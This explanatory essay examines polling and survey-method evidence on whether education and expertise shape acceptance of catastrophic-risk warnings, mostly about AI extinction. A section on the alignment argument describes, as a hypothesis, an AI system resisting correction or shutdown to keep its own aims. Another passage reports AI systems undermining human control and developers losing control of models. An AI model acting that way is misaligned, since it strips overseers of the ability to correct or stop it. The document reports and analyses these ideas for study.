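# Why educated elites and lay publics differ in accepting novel catastrophic risk claims

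## What is being compared: kinds of elite, kinds of belief

A novel catastrophic risk is a possible very large disaster with little or no precedent for estimating how often it happens. Standard examples are asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and a loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Many are also existential risks, meaning they could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People vary widely in how readily they believe warnings about such disasters, and psychologists, political scientists and pollsters have studied whether education, expertise and political outlook explain the variation. They have found that educated people are more sceptical than the public in some cases and less sceptical in others, depending on the risk, the question asked and the kind of elite.

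Two polls asked very different groups, US voters and Harvard undergraduates, about the same sentence on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Seven weeks later the polling firm YouGov put the statement to 1,001 US voters, and 70% agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. In April 2024, *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of 273 students agreed with it.

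The thirty-point gap between the two polls is large, but it doesn't show that an educated elite is more sceptical. Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the figures in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports on a talk at Harvard, and caution that the polls differ in population, timing and context. The polls were taken nine months apart. The students also had a "neutral" option on a five-point scale, so the 60% who did not agree include people who had no view either way.

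Age also complicates the comparison. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) put the CAIS statement to 2,407 US adults in early June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the population agreed. Agreement was lowest among people aged 18 to 24, although a majority of them still agreed. A sample of undergraduates would therefore probably show less agreement than a sample of voters even if education made no difference. The AI Policy Institute's figure from about six weeks later was 11 points higher than the 59%, although both surveys aimed at the general population. Nationality matters too. In a UK government survey of several countries, agreement with a nearly identical sentence ranged from 56% in South Korea to 40% in Germany, so a sample can match Harvard's figure without coming from an elite university.

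Sponsorship explains less than one might expect, because both sponsors had some sympathy with the warning. The AI Policy Institute exists to advocate regulation of advanced AI, and it urges politicians to act in its release. A student AI safety group collaborated on the Harvard survey. The make-up of the Harvard sample probably raised the 40% a little, because computer science students were over-represented, and Hirabayashi and colleagues found more agreement among the 98 respondents who had taken a class on AI than among the 175 who had not.

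The samples also do not match the groups the comparison needs, because undergraduates do not yet have degrees and a national sample of voters includes many people who do.

### Education, expertise and office

"Elite" can refer to education, expertise or public office. The educated elite here means people with at least a university degree. Domain experts, such as astronomers who track asteroids, work on the hazard or technology in question. Office holders are people with public power, from town councillors to ministers. The lay public is everyone who is not a domain expert, whatever their education, so it overlaps with the educated elite. A law professor, for example, belongs to both groups when the subject is asteroids.

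Education might make people more receptive to an unfamiliar warning by giving them practice in following long arguments about things they have never seen. It could also make them less receptive if it teaches them to distrust dramatic claims or to care how a belief sounds to their peers. Some evidence suggests that the effect varies from one fear to another, even within a single group. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Officials with more education were more worried about AI surveillance, less worried about AI making war between great powers more likely, and more optimistic about innovation.

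Domain experts have specialist knowledge and often a career that depends on the subject. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a public lecture for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the law professor Jonathan Wiener argued that experts tend to worry less than the public about familiar, vivid dangers but more about rare global catastrophes. Experts' greater concern may partly reflect who enters the field, because people who already think a hazard is serious are more likely to make it their profession. AI complicates Wiener's thesis because working on the technology is a different job from working on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that the experts least familiar with these concepts were also the least concerned.

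Office holders face different pressures, chiefly lack of time and the need to answer to voters. Hatz and colleagues found that 52% of the local officials they surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes similar conditions in the UK. Members of Parliament typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. They engaged more readily with a topic when they could see that it mattered to constituents. About one in three went on to back her group's campaign, which acknowledges an extinction risk from AI. That share is weak evidence about Parliament as a whole, because it comes from a campaigner's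 own account of people who had agreed to meet her. Her remarks on staff and time are more useful, since they suggest that politicians who say nothing about a risk may lack time rather than disbelieve it.

Holding office may change people's thinking less than these pressures imply. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, summarise Kertzer's 2022 analysis of parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups' responses differed measurably in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Their foreign policy attitudes were also similar once Kertzer allowed for demographic differences. Foreign policy is a very different subject from human extinction, but the result is a good reason to check what sort of people hold office before attributing their opinions to the office itself.

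### Five ways to accept a warning

"Accepting" a risk is just as loose a term. It can mean thinking a disaster is possible, giving it a probability, worrying about it, ranking it above other issues, or supporting action against it. Results from surveys of Americans on AI differ widely depending on which of these the pollster asks about.

People accept that a catastrophe is possible more readily than they judge it likely or worry about it. In the AI Policy Institute poll of July 2023, 76% of voters believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, a minority of high answers raised the average to 26%, while the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. Worry was lower still, with an estimated 68% of adults worrying "only a little bit" or not at all in daily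 life about AI's negative effects.

Ranking involves salience, which is how much an issue occupies people unprompted compared with other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. The Harvard students showed a similar pattern when asked to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, with nine answers about extinction and 44 about jobs.

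Pollsters can also ask people to rank hazards rather than political issues. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), US adults chose up to three causes of human extinction that they thought most likely. Nuclear war came first with 55%, while 26% chose a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI.

Support for action can be very high where worry and salience are low. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That survey ran about a week after the one in which 6% of respondents put AI among their top two issues.

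An invented respondent shows how one person can produce all of these results without contradicting herself. Ruth is a 50-year-old accountant with a master's degree. She thinks AI could cause human extinction and, when pressed for a number, says 2% by the end of the century. She hardly ever thinks about it. Her top two issues are health care and the cost of living, since she is paying for her mother's nursing home. She would still vote for a law requiring an off switch, because 2% of eight billion people is 160 million, and an off switch seems to her a small precaution against a loss of that size. A pollster who read her the CAIS statement would record that she agrees with it. The Argument's poll would place her among the people who neither expect extinction nor care much about AI, and Rethink Priorities would count her with the unworried 68%.

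If a researcher took Ruth's probability to represent graduates and her neighbour's support for an off switch to represent everyone else, the elite and the public would seem to differ even if they agreed on everything. The CAIS statement is poorly suited to finding such gaps because it mixes ranking with support for action and does not ask for a probability. Ruth can agree with it while putting the danger at 2%, and someone who puts the danger at 20% can disagree, perhaps because he thinks governments would only make things worse. Respondents can also agree without ranking any other issue lower. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support the specific policies that would put it into practice.

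### What makes a risk claim novel

Someone who doubts a warning about house fires can look up how often houses burn. That figure is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened or claims of a given kind have proved true. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, reviewed 109 papers on rare disasters and found that past frequency is often an unreliable guide to their probability. Such events typically have no recent precedent or combine familiar hazards in a new way. They also note that some people overestimate how often these disasters happen, while others dismiss them entirely.

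People also lack personal experience of such catastrophes, and experience corrects many everyday misjudgements. Wiener's explanation for public neglect, as summarised by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, starts with this lack of experience. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, and there are no examples of a disaster that has never happened. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. Societies often learn to manage shared problems by first getting them wrong a few times, but they may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe of this size. Wiener thinks the best reason for precaution is this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself.

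People are left with argument and testimony, and most rely on both, following some of the reasoning themselves and deciding whose word to take. Education and expertise might therefore matter more for novel risks than for ordinary ones, because education affects how well someone can assess the reasoning, and expertise affects whose word seems worth taking.

Asteroids, pandemics and AI are novel to different degrees. Astronomers can estimate a rough base rate for large asteroid strikes from craters and telescope surveys, but nobody alive has seen a large impact, and lay people have to take the estimate on trust. By contrast, nearly every adult has lived through a pandemic. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, remarked when the statement came out that the public had paid pandemics no attention before COVID-19. Natural outbreaks give people a vivid idea of what an engineered pandemic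 would be like, but very little idea of how likely one is. Loss of control over AI has neither a base rate nor a remembered example, so the lay public depends more on argument and testimony here than in the other two cases.

### The AI alignment argument

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Arguments that failure could be catastrophic vary in detail, but most of them have roughly this form:

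1. Engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot read off from the code what a system will aim at.
2. Companies are making these systems more capable and giving them more freedom to act on their own.
3. A system whose aims differ from what its developers intended may work out that correction or shutdown would prevent it from achieving them, and may resist.
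4. If such a system were capable enough to succeed, people could lose control of it permanently, and extinction is one possible result.

As García Martínez explains to parliamentarians, the argument requires only that a system correctly infer that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own goals. The system need not be conscious or malicious. A sceptic can deny, for example, that training produces the stable aims that step 3 needs, or expect developers to notice and repair the fault before step 4.

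*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes cases in which people give up control passively, so the numbered argument covers only one route to the outcome. Experts' views on how likely loss of control is vary widely, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas. By August, the Singapore document could cite evidence of AI systems using limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about separate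 components of the danger, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

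## What polls show about education and fear of AI catastrophe

By autumn 2026, a large majority of Americans told pollsters they saw AI as a possible threat to humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Politico had commissioned a similar poll of 2,064 adults two weeks earlier. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that only 22% saw a very small risk or none. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that most Americans worried about AI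 models acting on their own to harm people.

The polls came at a time of unusual publicity, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Question wording also matters. When YouGov asked in March 2026 whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41% said they were.

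Some people who fear for human survival are thinking of human misuse of AI rather than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most people still consider control important when a pollster raises it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

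All of these figures combine adults of every education level, so they show how common the fear is but not how it varies with education. Press accounts of Politico's poll compare Americans by party and mention sex and age, but not education. US pollsters also often divide only their white respondents by education, because that division has mattered so much in recent elections. CBS News/YouGov (2026) did this in the tables it published in May. Seeing how education matters therefore requires polls with broader questions about AI.

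### Graduates are more hopeful and slightly more worried

The most useful poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and reported separate results for people with and without a four-year degree. It found that 86% of graduates were concerned about AI, compared with 77% of non-graduates.

Nearly all of the nine-point difference between graduates and non-graduates comes from mild concern. Among graduates, 47% were somewhat concerned and 39% very concerned, compared with 39% and 38% of non-graduates. Non-graduates were more likely to be not at all concerned (10% to 5%) or to give no answer. Strong concern varied far more by gender and party, with 44% of women and 32% of men very concerned and a 21-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

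Graduates in the same poll were also more likely to be excited about AI (43%, against 31% of non-graduates) and less likely to be "not excited at all" (24% against 38%). This is compatible with their being slightly more anxious about it, since someone can expect AI to be both useful and dangerous. Whether graduates appear more favourable to AI than non-graduates therefore depends on whether a poll asks about hopes or fears.

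When polls ask people to weigh their hopes for AI against their fears, more educated people are not consistently more or less negative than others. After an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken around the start of March 2026, the Republican pollster Micah Roberts said that "negativity toward AI drops as people become higher-educated" (The Greek Courier, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll three months later asked only about AI's effects on the economy. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) reports that 32% of graduates in that poll were more negative than positive about those effects, against 29% of all adults. This difference is small enough to be chance, but the poll does not show the pattern Roberts described.

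Graduates were already more enthusiastic about AI before chatbots became popular. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, gave Americans a short definition of AI with five examples of its uses, and asked whether they supported developing it further. Overall, 41% supported it and 22% were opposed. Support was 57% among people with a four-year degree and 29% among people with a high school education or less. That 28-point gap is one of the largest education differences in any poll on AI, partly because the comparison leaves out people who went to college but didn't complete a four-year degree. Quinnipiac counts them as non-graduates, which probably narrows its gap.

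Zhang and Dafoe suggested that groups whose jobs are easier to automate might be less keen on AI. They cite an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development which found that less educated workers in rich countries have jobs at higher risk of automation. This explanation fits 2026 less well, because in Quinnipiac's March poll 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If fear of job losses once divided people by class, it had largely stopped doing so by then, although it may still be more personal for someone with little to fall back on.

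Graduates seem to expect AI to help people at work but harm society. In an older Elon University poll about AI's effects by 2040, they were more likely than people with a high school education or less to expect mostly negative effects on privacy, elections, wealth inequality and civility. Yet 46% of graduates expected AI to be mostly good for people's day-to-day work, compared with 21% of the less educated group. Elon University's *Elon survey finds most Americans believe human purpose is in peril* (2026) reports a similar mixture, with daily users of AI describing some personal satisfaction and useful results while adults in general feared that AI would weaken social bonds.

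In the older poll, graduates worried about familiar harms getting worse. A person can be very pessimistic about elections and privacy without thinking about extinction, so greater pessimism about such harms is weak evidence of greater belief in catastrophe.

### Separating education from what comes with it

Graduates differ from other people in many ways besides education. They tend to earn more and use AI more. In March 2026 YouGov found that 73% of graduates had used AI, compared with 60% of non-graduates. The difference is wider at work, where 50% of workers with a degree used AI, compared with 22% of those without one, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

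An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 30% of AI users and 50% of non-users expect AI to harm the country, whatever their education. Suppose also that 70 of every 100 graduates use AI, compared with 40 of every 100 non-graduates. Then 36% of graduates will expect harm (30% of the 70 users plus 50% of the 30 non-users), compared with 42% of non-graduates. A pollster would report a six-point education gap even though a degree makes no difference to anyone's opinion.

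The remedy is to compare graduates who use AI with non-graduates who use it, and to do the same for non-users. With several traits to allow for, the groups soon become too small to compare directly, and researchers use a regression instead. A simple one looks like this:

*concern = a + b₁ × degree + b₂ × age + b₃ × sex + b₄ × income + b₅ × AI use + error*

Here "degree" is 1 for a graduate and 0 for anyone else. Software finds the values of *a* and the *b*s that minimize the sum of the squared errors. *b₁* is then the estimated difference in concern between graduates and non-graduates of the same age, sex, income and AI use. In the invented example, *b₁* would be zero.

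The choice of question also matters when comparing people who use AI with those who don't. In summer 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. An older YouGov poll about AI ending humanity found the opposite pattern, with 63% of frequent users at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Since graduates use AI more, their habits could make them seem less worried about its effect on the country, and more worried about extinction, than they otherwise would. The two polls are some years apart, so the relation between use and fear may also have changed.

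Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation for graduates' greater concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of graduates said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, against 39% of non-graduates. Concern was lowest, at 70%, among people who said they knew hardly anything, and around 80% in every other group. If only self-rated knowledge affected concern, graduates would be about two points more concerned than non-graduates, far less than the nine points Quinnipiac found. Income is unlikely to explain the rest. Only 31% of people in households earning over $200,000 were very concerned, against 39 or 40% in every lower bracket, so graduates' higher incomes should, if anything, narrow the gap.

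A degree often leads to an office job, and an office job to daily use of AI. If daily use changes people's opinions of AI, that change is part of education's effect, and a regression that holds AI use constant removes it from the estimate. The adjusted figure is the right one for judging whether the classroom itself changes how people think about AI, but the raw gap is better for judging whether graduates as a group believe warnings more readily.

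Zhang and Dafoe ran a regression with eleven demographic variables, including age, sex, race, income and programming experience. A four-year degree still predicted support for developing AI, so income and programming experience didn't fully explain graduates' support in that survey. However, they measured support, and people can support developing AI while fearing what it may become.

### How little demographics explain

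The best source for a regression on worry is an October 2025 study of 403 people for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and research on reasoning. Travis M. describes the study in *What's scaring people about AI?* Participants read short explanations of 16 possible problems, from scams and deepfakes to autonomous weapons and the suffering of AI systems, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and tried to predict the average from twelve traits, including education, income, social class, political outlook and knowledge of AI.

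Education was not a notable predictor of concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual were notably associated with more concern, and both effects were modest. All twelve traits together explained 8% of the variance. Even that figure is slightly inflated, because twelve irrelevant traits would be expected to explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size.

The 8% figure shows that demographics are a poor guide to how worried a person is, but it is compatible with a real, small education gap. Opinions vary so much within any group that large differences between groups explain little of the total variation. If about four in ten of Quinnipiac's respondents had degrees, its nine-point gap in concern would account for roughly 1% of the variation in who was concerned. Even a gap as wide as Zhang and Dafoe's, 57% against 29%, would account for only about 8% if the two groups were equal in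 size.

The weak result for education is the stronger evidence against a large gap, but it has limits. The model also included income and social class, which overlap so much with education that their effects can be hard to separate in a regression on 403 people. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and reading 16 explanations may have offset differences in what they knew beforehand. Averaging the ratings also mixes fear of catastrophe with fear of scams.

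The researchers found no demographic trait that had a correlation above 0.15 with ratings of one specific problem, people ceding more and more control to AI systems. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Education therefore had at most a weak relation to worry about gradual loss of control, before any adjustment for income or class.

### Officials and Europeans

Comparing officials with the public rarely isolates the role of education, because the two groups also differ in age, income and profession. Comparing officials with one another is more informative. Hatz and colleagues found that better-educated local officials worried more about AI surveillance. Similarly, graduates in the Elon University poll were more pessimistic about privacy.

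National security specialists appear to take loss of control seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers in this field. Its report, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili), found that most of them expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, within a few years. They were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A sizeable minority feared very harmful consequences, so some respondents presumably expected AI to escape human control without causing a disaster.

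These answers may understate the concern the same people would have expressed later in the year. The survey closed before the 2026 cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models, and Tkeshelashvili writes in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that they would surely have influenced the results. The survey is still a poor test of education's effect, because security professionals think about threats for a living and a sample of 111 of them cannot represent graduates in general or legislators. But it does count against the idea that well-educated people with influence over policy routinely dismiss the danger.

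Evidence from outside the United States is older and concerns attitudes to AI in general. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 survey for the European Commission in which Europeans with more years of education were more likely to think AI good for society and less likely to think that it steals jobs. The American figures on enthusiasm show the same pattern. Large majorities already wanted caution, with 88% of Europeans agreeing that robots and AI need careful management and 82% of Americans agreeing with a nearly identical statement in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

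### The gap for each kind of question

The size of the education gap depends mainly on what the pollster asks about. It is widest for enthusiasm and narrowest for strong concern.

| Question | Graduates | Comparison group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports developing AI | 57% | 29% (high school or less) | Zhang and Dafoe |
| Expects AI to be mostly good for daily work | 46% | 21% (high school or less) | Elon University |
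| Excited about AI | 43% | 31% (no four-year degree) | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Hardly ever trusts information from AI | 19% | 32% (no four-year degree) | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 86% | 77% (no four-year degree) | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| More negative than positive about AI's economic effects | 32% | 29% (all adults) | RealClearPolling |
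| Finds AI moving faster than expected | 53% | 50% (no four-year degree) | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Very concerned about AI | 39% | 38% (no four-year degree) | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |

The evidence on whether education is related to fear of extinction is indirect. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. Many of those workers presumably have degrees, though they also know more about technology than most graduates do. Together with the one-point gap in strong concern and the weak correlations in the Clearer Thinking study, this suggests that American graduates and non-graduates fear an AI catastrophe about equally. The evidence is consistent with a difference of several points in either direction, but hard to reconcile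 with one of thirty points, like the gap between Harvard students and US voters on the CAIS statement. Most of that gap therefore probably comes from something other than education.

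## What a "yes" in a survey means

If education explains little of the thirty-point gap between Harvard students and US voters on the CAIS statement, some of the gap may come from how people answer survey questions. Few people have an opinion about human extinction ready when a pollster calls. Many form one in a few seconds, and the wording, the answer options and the preceding questions can all affect their answer. If these effects differ between graduates and non-graduates, a poll can show a false difference in belief or hide a real one.

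### Answering a question for the first time

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four stages. The respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and chooses an option to report it. Respondents may recall an opinion they already hold, but if they have never considered the subject, they have to form one while answering.

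Suppose a pollster phones Daniel, a dentist who has never thought about AI and extinction, and asks how likely AI is to end the human race. Daniel has to decide what "AI" means here, and he pictures a robot from a film. The first things he remembers about AI are a headline about a scientist's warning and a chatbot that got his train times wrong. The headline sounded serious and the chatbot seemed harmless, so he vaguely feels that extinction could happen, and he picks the nearest option, "somewhat likely". The pollster now counts him among the people who think AI is likely to cause extinction, although he had no opinion about it before the call.

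Earlier questions can affect how people interpret an unfamiliar subject. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured it. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because they took the bill for a measure against inflation. When the researchers scattered the same questions through the questionnaire, support was only 8.8%. In a similar test on another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was.

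Questions about AI and extinction may be clear enough to avoid this problem. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected to the question order, so YouGov ran a second poll without the earlier question and let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

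What people take "AI" to mean may matter more. In an early 2023 survey, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a similar question that April and estimated that 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine something hostile, but the surveys also offered different answer options, and it could not establish the cause.

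Deadlines and answer options can change results just as much. YouGov's second poll set no time limit, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the same month, Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods and found that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. It also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which would have suited Daniel better than "somewhat likely".

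People do not always go through all four stages carefully. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, calls it "satisficing" when they settle for an answer that is merely good enough. In extreme cases, people skip retrieval and judgement and pick whatever looks reasonable. They do this more when a question is hard, when they have little practice thinking about the topic, and when they have little reason to try. Some respondents have even given opinions on things that do not exist.

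A hurried answer can still be informative. Krosnick also found that people who claim to have no opinion express valid views when interviewers press them, and that these views help predict other things about them. A pollster can learn something about Daniel's general impression of AI from his "somewhat likely", but the answer is weak evidence that he has accepted an argument about extinction.

### Agreeing with anything

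The best-known reason people say yes without conviction is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says. One cause is politeness. Krosnick favours the explanation that people look for reasons to agree before they look for reasons to disagree, and that tired or uninterested people stop before the second step. Across seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.

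Acquiescence could produce an education gap in a poll even if graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to believe a claim. Suppose 20% of each group believe that AI will cause extinction. Suppose also that, among the people who do not believe it, 5% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates agree with any statement a pollster reads out. The poll will then show 24% of graduates agreeing (20% plus 5% of the other 80%) and 36% of non-graduates (20% plus 20% of the other 80%), a gap of 12 points.

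A pollster can detect the problem by reading the opposite statement, "AI will not cause extinction," to a random half of the sample. If believers are as prone to automatic agreement as everyone else, some of them will agree with this statement even though they think it is false. Only 19% of graduates and 16% of non-graduates will reject it, so non-graduates will look less worried than graduates.

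| Group | Truly believe it | Agree that AI will cause extinction | Reject the opposite statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20% | 24% | 19% | 5 points |
| Non-graduates | 20% | 36% | 16% | 20 points |

The last column equals the share of each group that agrees with anything. This holds in general. If *p* is the share who truly believe a statement and *a* the share who agree with anything, then

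*agree with the statement = p + a(1 − p)*

*reject its opposite = p(1 − a)*

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves *a*. The pollster can then work out *p* as well, by dividing the share who reject the opposite by 1 − *a*. For non-graduates that is 16% divided by 0.8, or 20%.

The effect is smaller in real studies than the hypothetical 20%. In ten studies that Krosnick reviewed, an average of 52% of respondents agreed with a statement and 42% disagreed with its opposite, so *a* is about 10%.

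The evidence on whether less educated people acquiesce more is mixed. Krosnick found that acquiescence was more common among people with limited cognitive skills and people who dislike thinking, but that as many studies failed to find a link with low social status as found one. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that link acquiescence to less education, and reports an experiment that points the same way. Interviewers testing a questionnaire asked some people whether they had understood a question in a deliberately implausible way, and asked others how they had understood it. People accepted the implausible reading over five times as often as others volunteered it, and the effect was stronger among the less educated. However, the researchers analysed only 67 interviews. Acquiescence also may not explain the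 whole difference, because recognising a suggested reading is easier than thinking of it unaided.

Research on conspiracy theories is closer to this subject because it also deals with dramatic claims that most people cannot check. Hill and Roberts showed in 2023 that acquiescence could inflate estimates of belief in such theories by up to 50%, and they reported that the bias was greater among less-educated people. They reversed the second finding in a 2025 correction to *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. The survey company had entered the missing education level of 14 people as −3105, and Hill and Roberts's software had treated this as a real number. With the error corrected, better-educated people appeared to acquiesce more.

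*Survey quality and acquiescence bias* traces this surprising result to bad data. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment on the original online platform and on a higher-quality panel. On the original platform, people who reported more education again showed more acquiescence. On the better panel, acquiescence averaged about 5 points and was unrelated to education. The most likely explanation is that some people on the original platform were answering carelessly and claiming degrees they didn't have. Questions designed to catch inattentive respondents did not fully solve the problem.

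The better panel is the best guide to a well-run online poll, where acquiescence probably raises every group's agreement by a few points but barely changes the gap between groups. Telephone and face-to-face surveys may differ because respondents may say yes out of politeness to the interviewer.

Acquiescence also cannot explain much of the gap on the CAIS statement. Suppose 40% of US voters truly agreed with it, the same share as among the Harvard students. To bring the total to 70%, half of the remaining voters would have had to agree with any statement regardless of its content. At Krosnick's average of 10%, the total would have reached only 46%.

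A study from June 2023 gives another reason to doubt that people simply say yes. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US residents for *P(doom) versus AI optimism* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Most of them disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", according to Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. In the same month, Rethink Priorities found that a majority of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement. If people had agreed automatically, both statements would have won majorities. People seem to have separated what governments should prioritize from what they worried about themselves.

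The study is a poor guide to how worried Americans are now. Although Hedrih's article is recent, the data are more than three years old. About half of the participants had also just spent at least ten minutes using a chatbot, which may have made AI seem less threatening.

### Naming the danger

A survey question that names a danger reminds some respondents of it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes, and 9% AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked a similar open question earlier, about 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands named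 AI.

In 2023, YouGov asked Britons to choose from a list of causes. AI was chosen by 17%, nearly twice the share who named it unaided for Rethink Priorities, while climate change was chosen by 38%, a smaller share than named it unaided. The figure for climate change was lower because people picked about two causes from YouGov's list but nearly always wrote down three for Rethink Priorities. That difference should have lowered the figure for AI too, but it was higher, so seeing AI on the list probably made more people think of it.

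Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that disappears when the survey lists AI as an option. Its April 2023 survey of Americans slightly supports the second reason. Respondents guessed on average that 18% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have attributed to others a belief they were embarrassed to admit, but they may also just be bad at guessing what others think.

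Rethink Priorities found no clear relation between education and naming AI in the British survey, though better-educated people mentioned nuclear weapons more. If graduates were especially afraid of looking silly, they should have named AI less often than other people. But only about 130 people can have named AI, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

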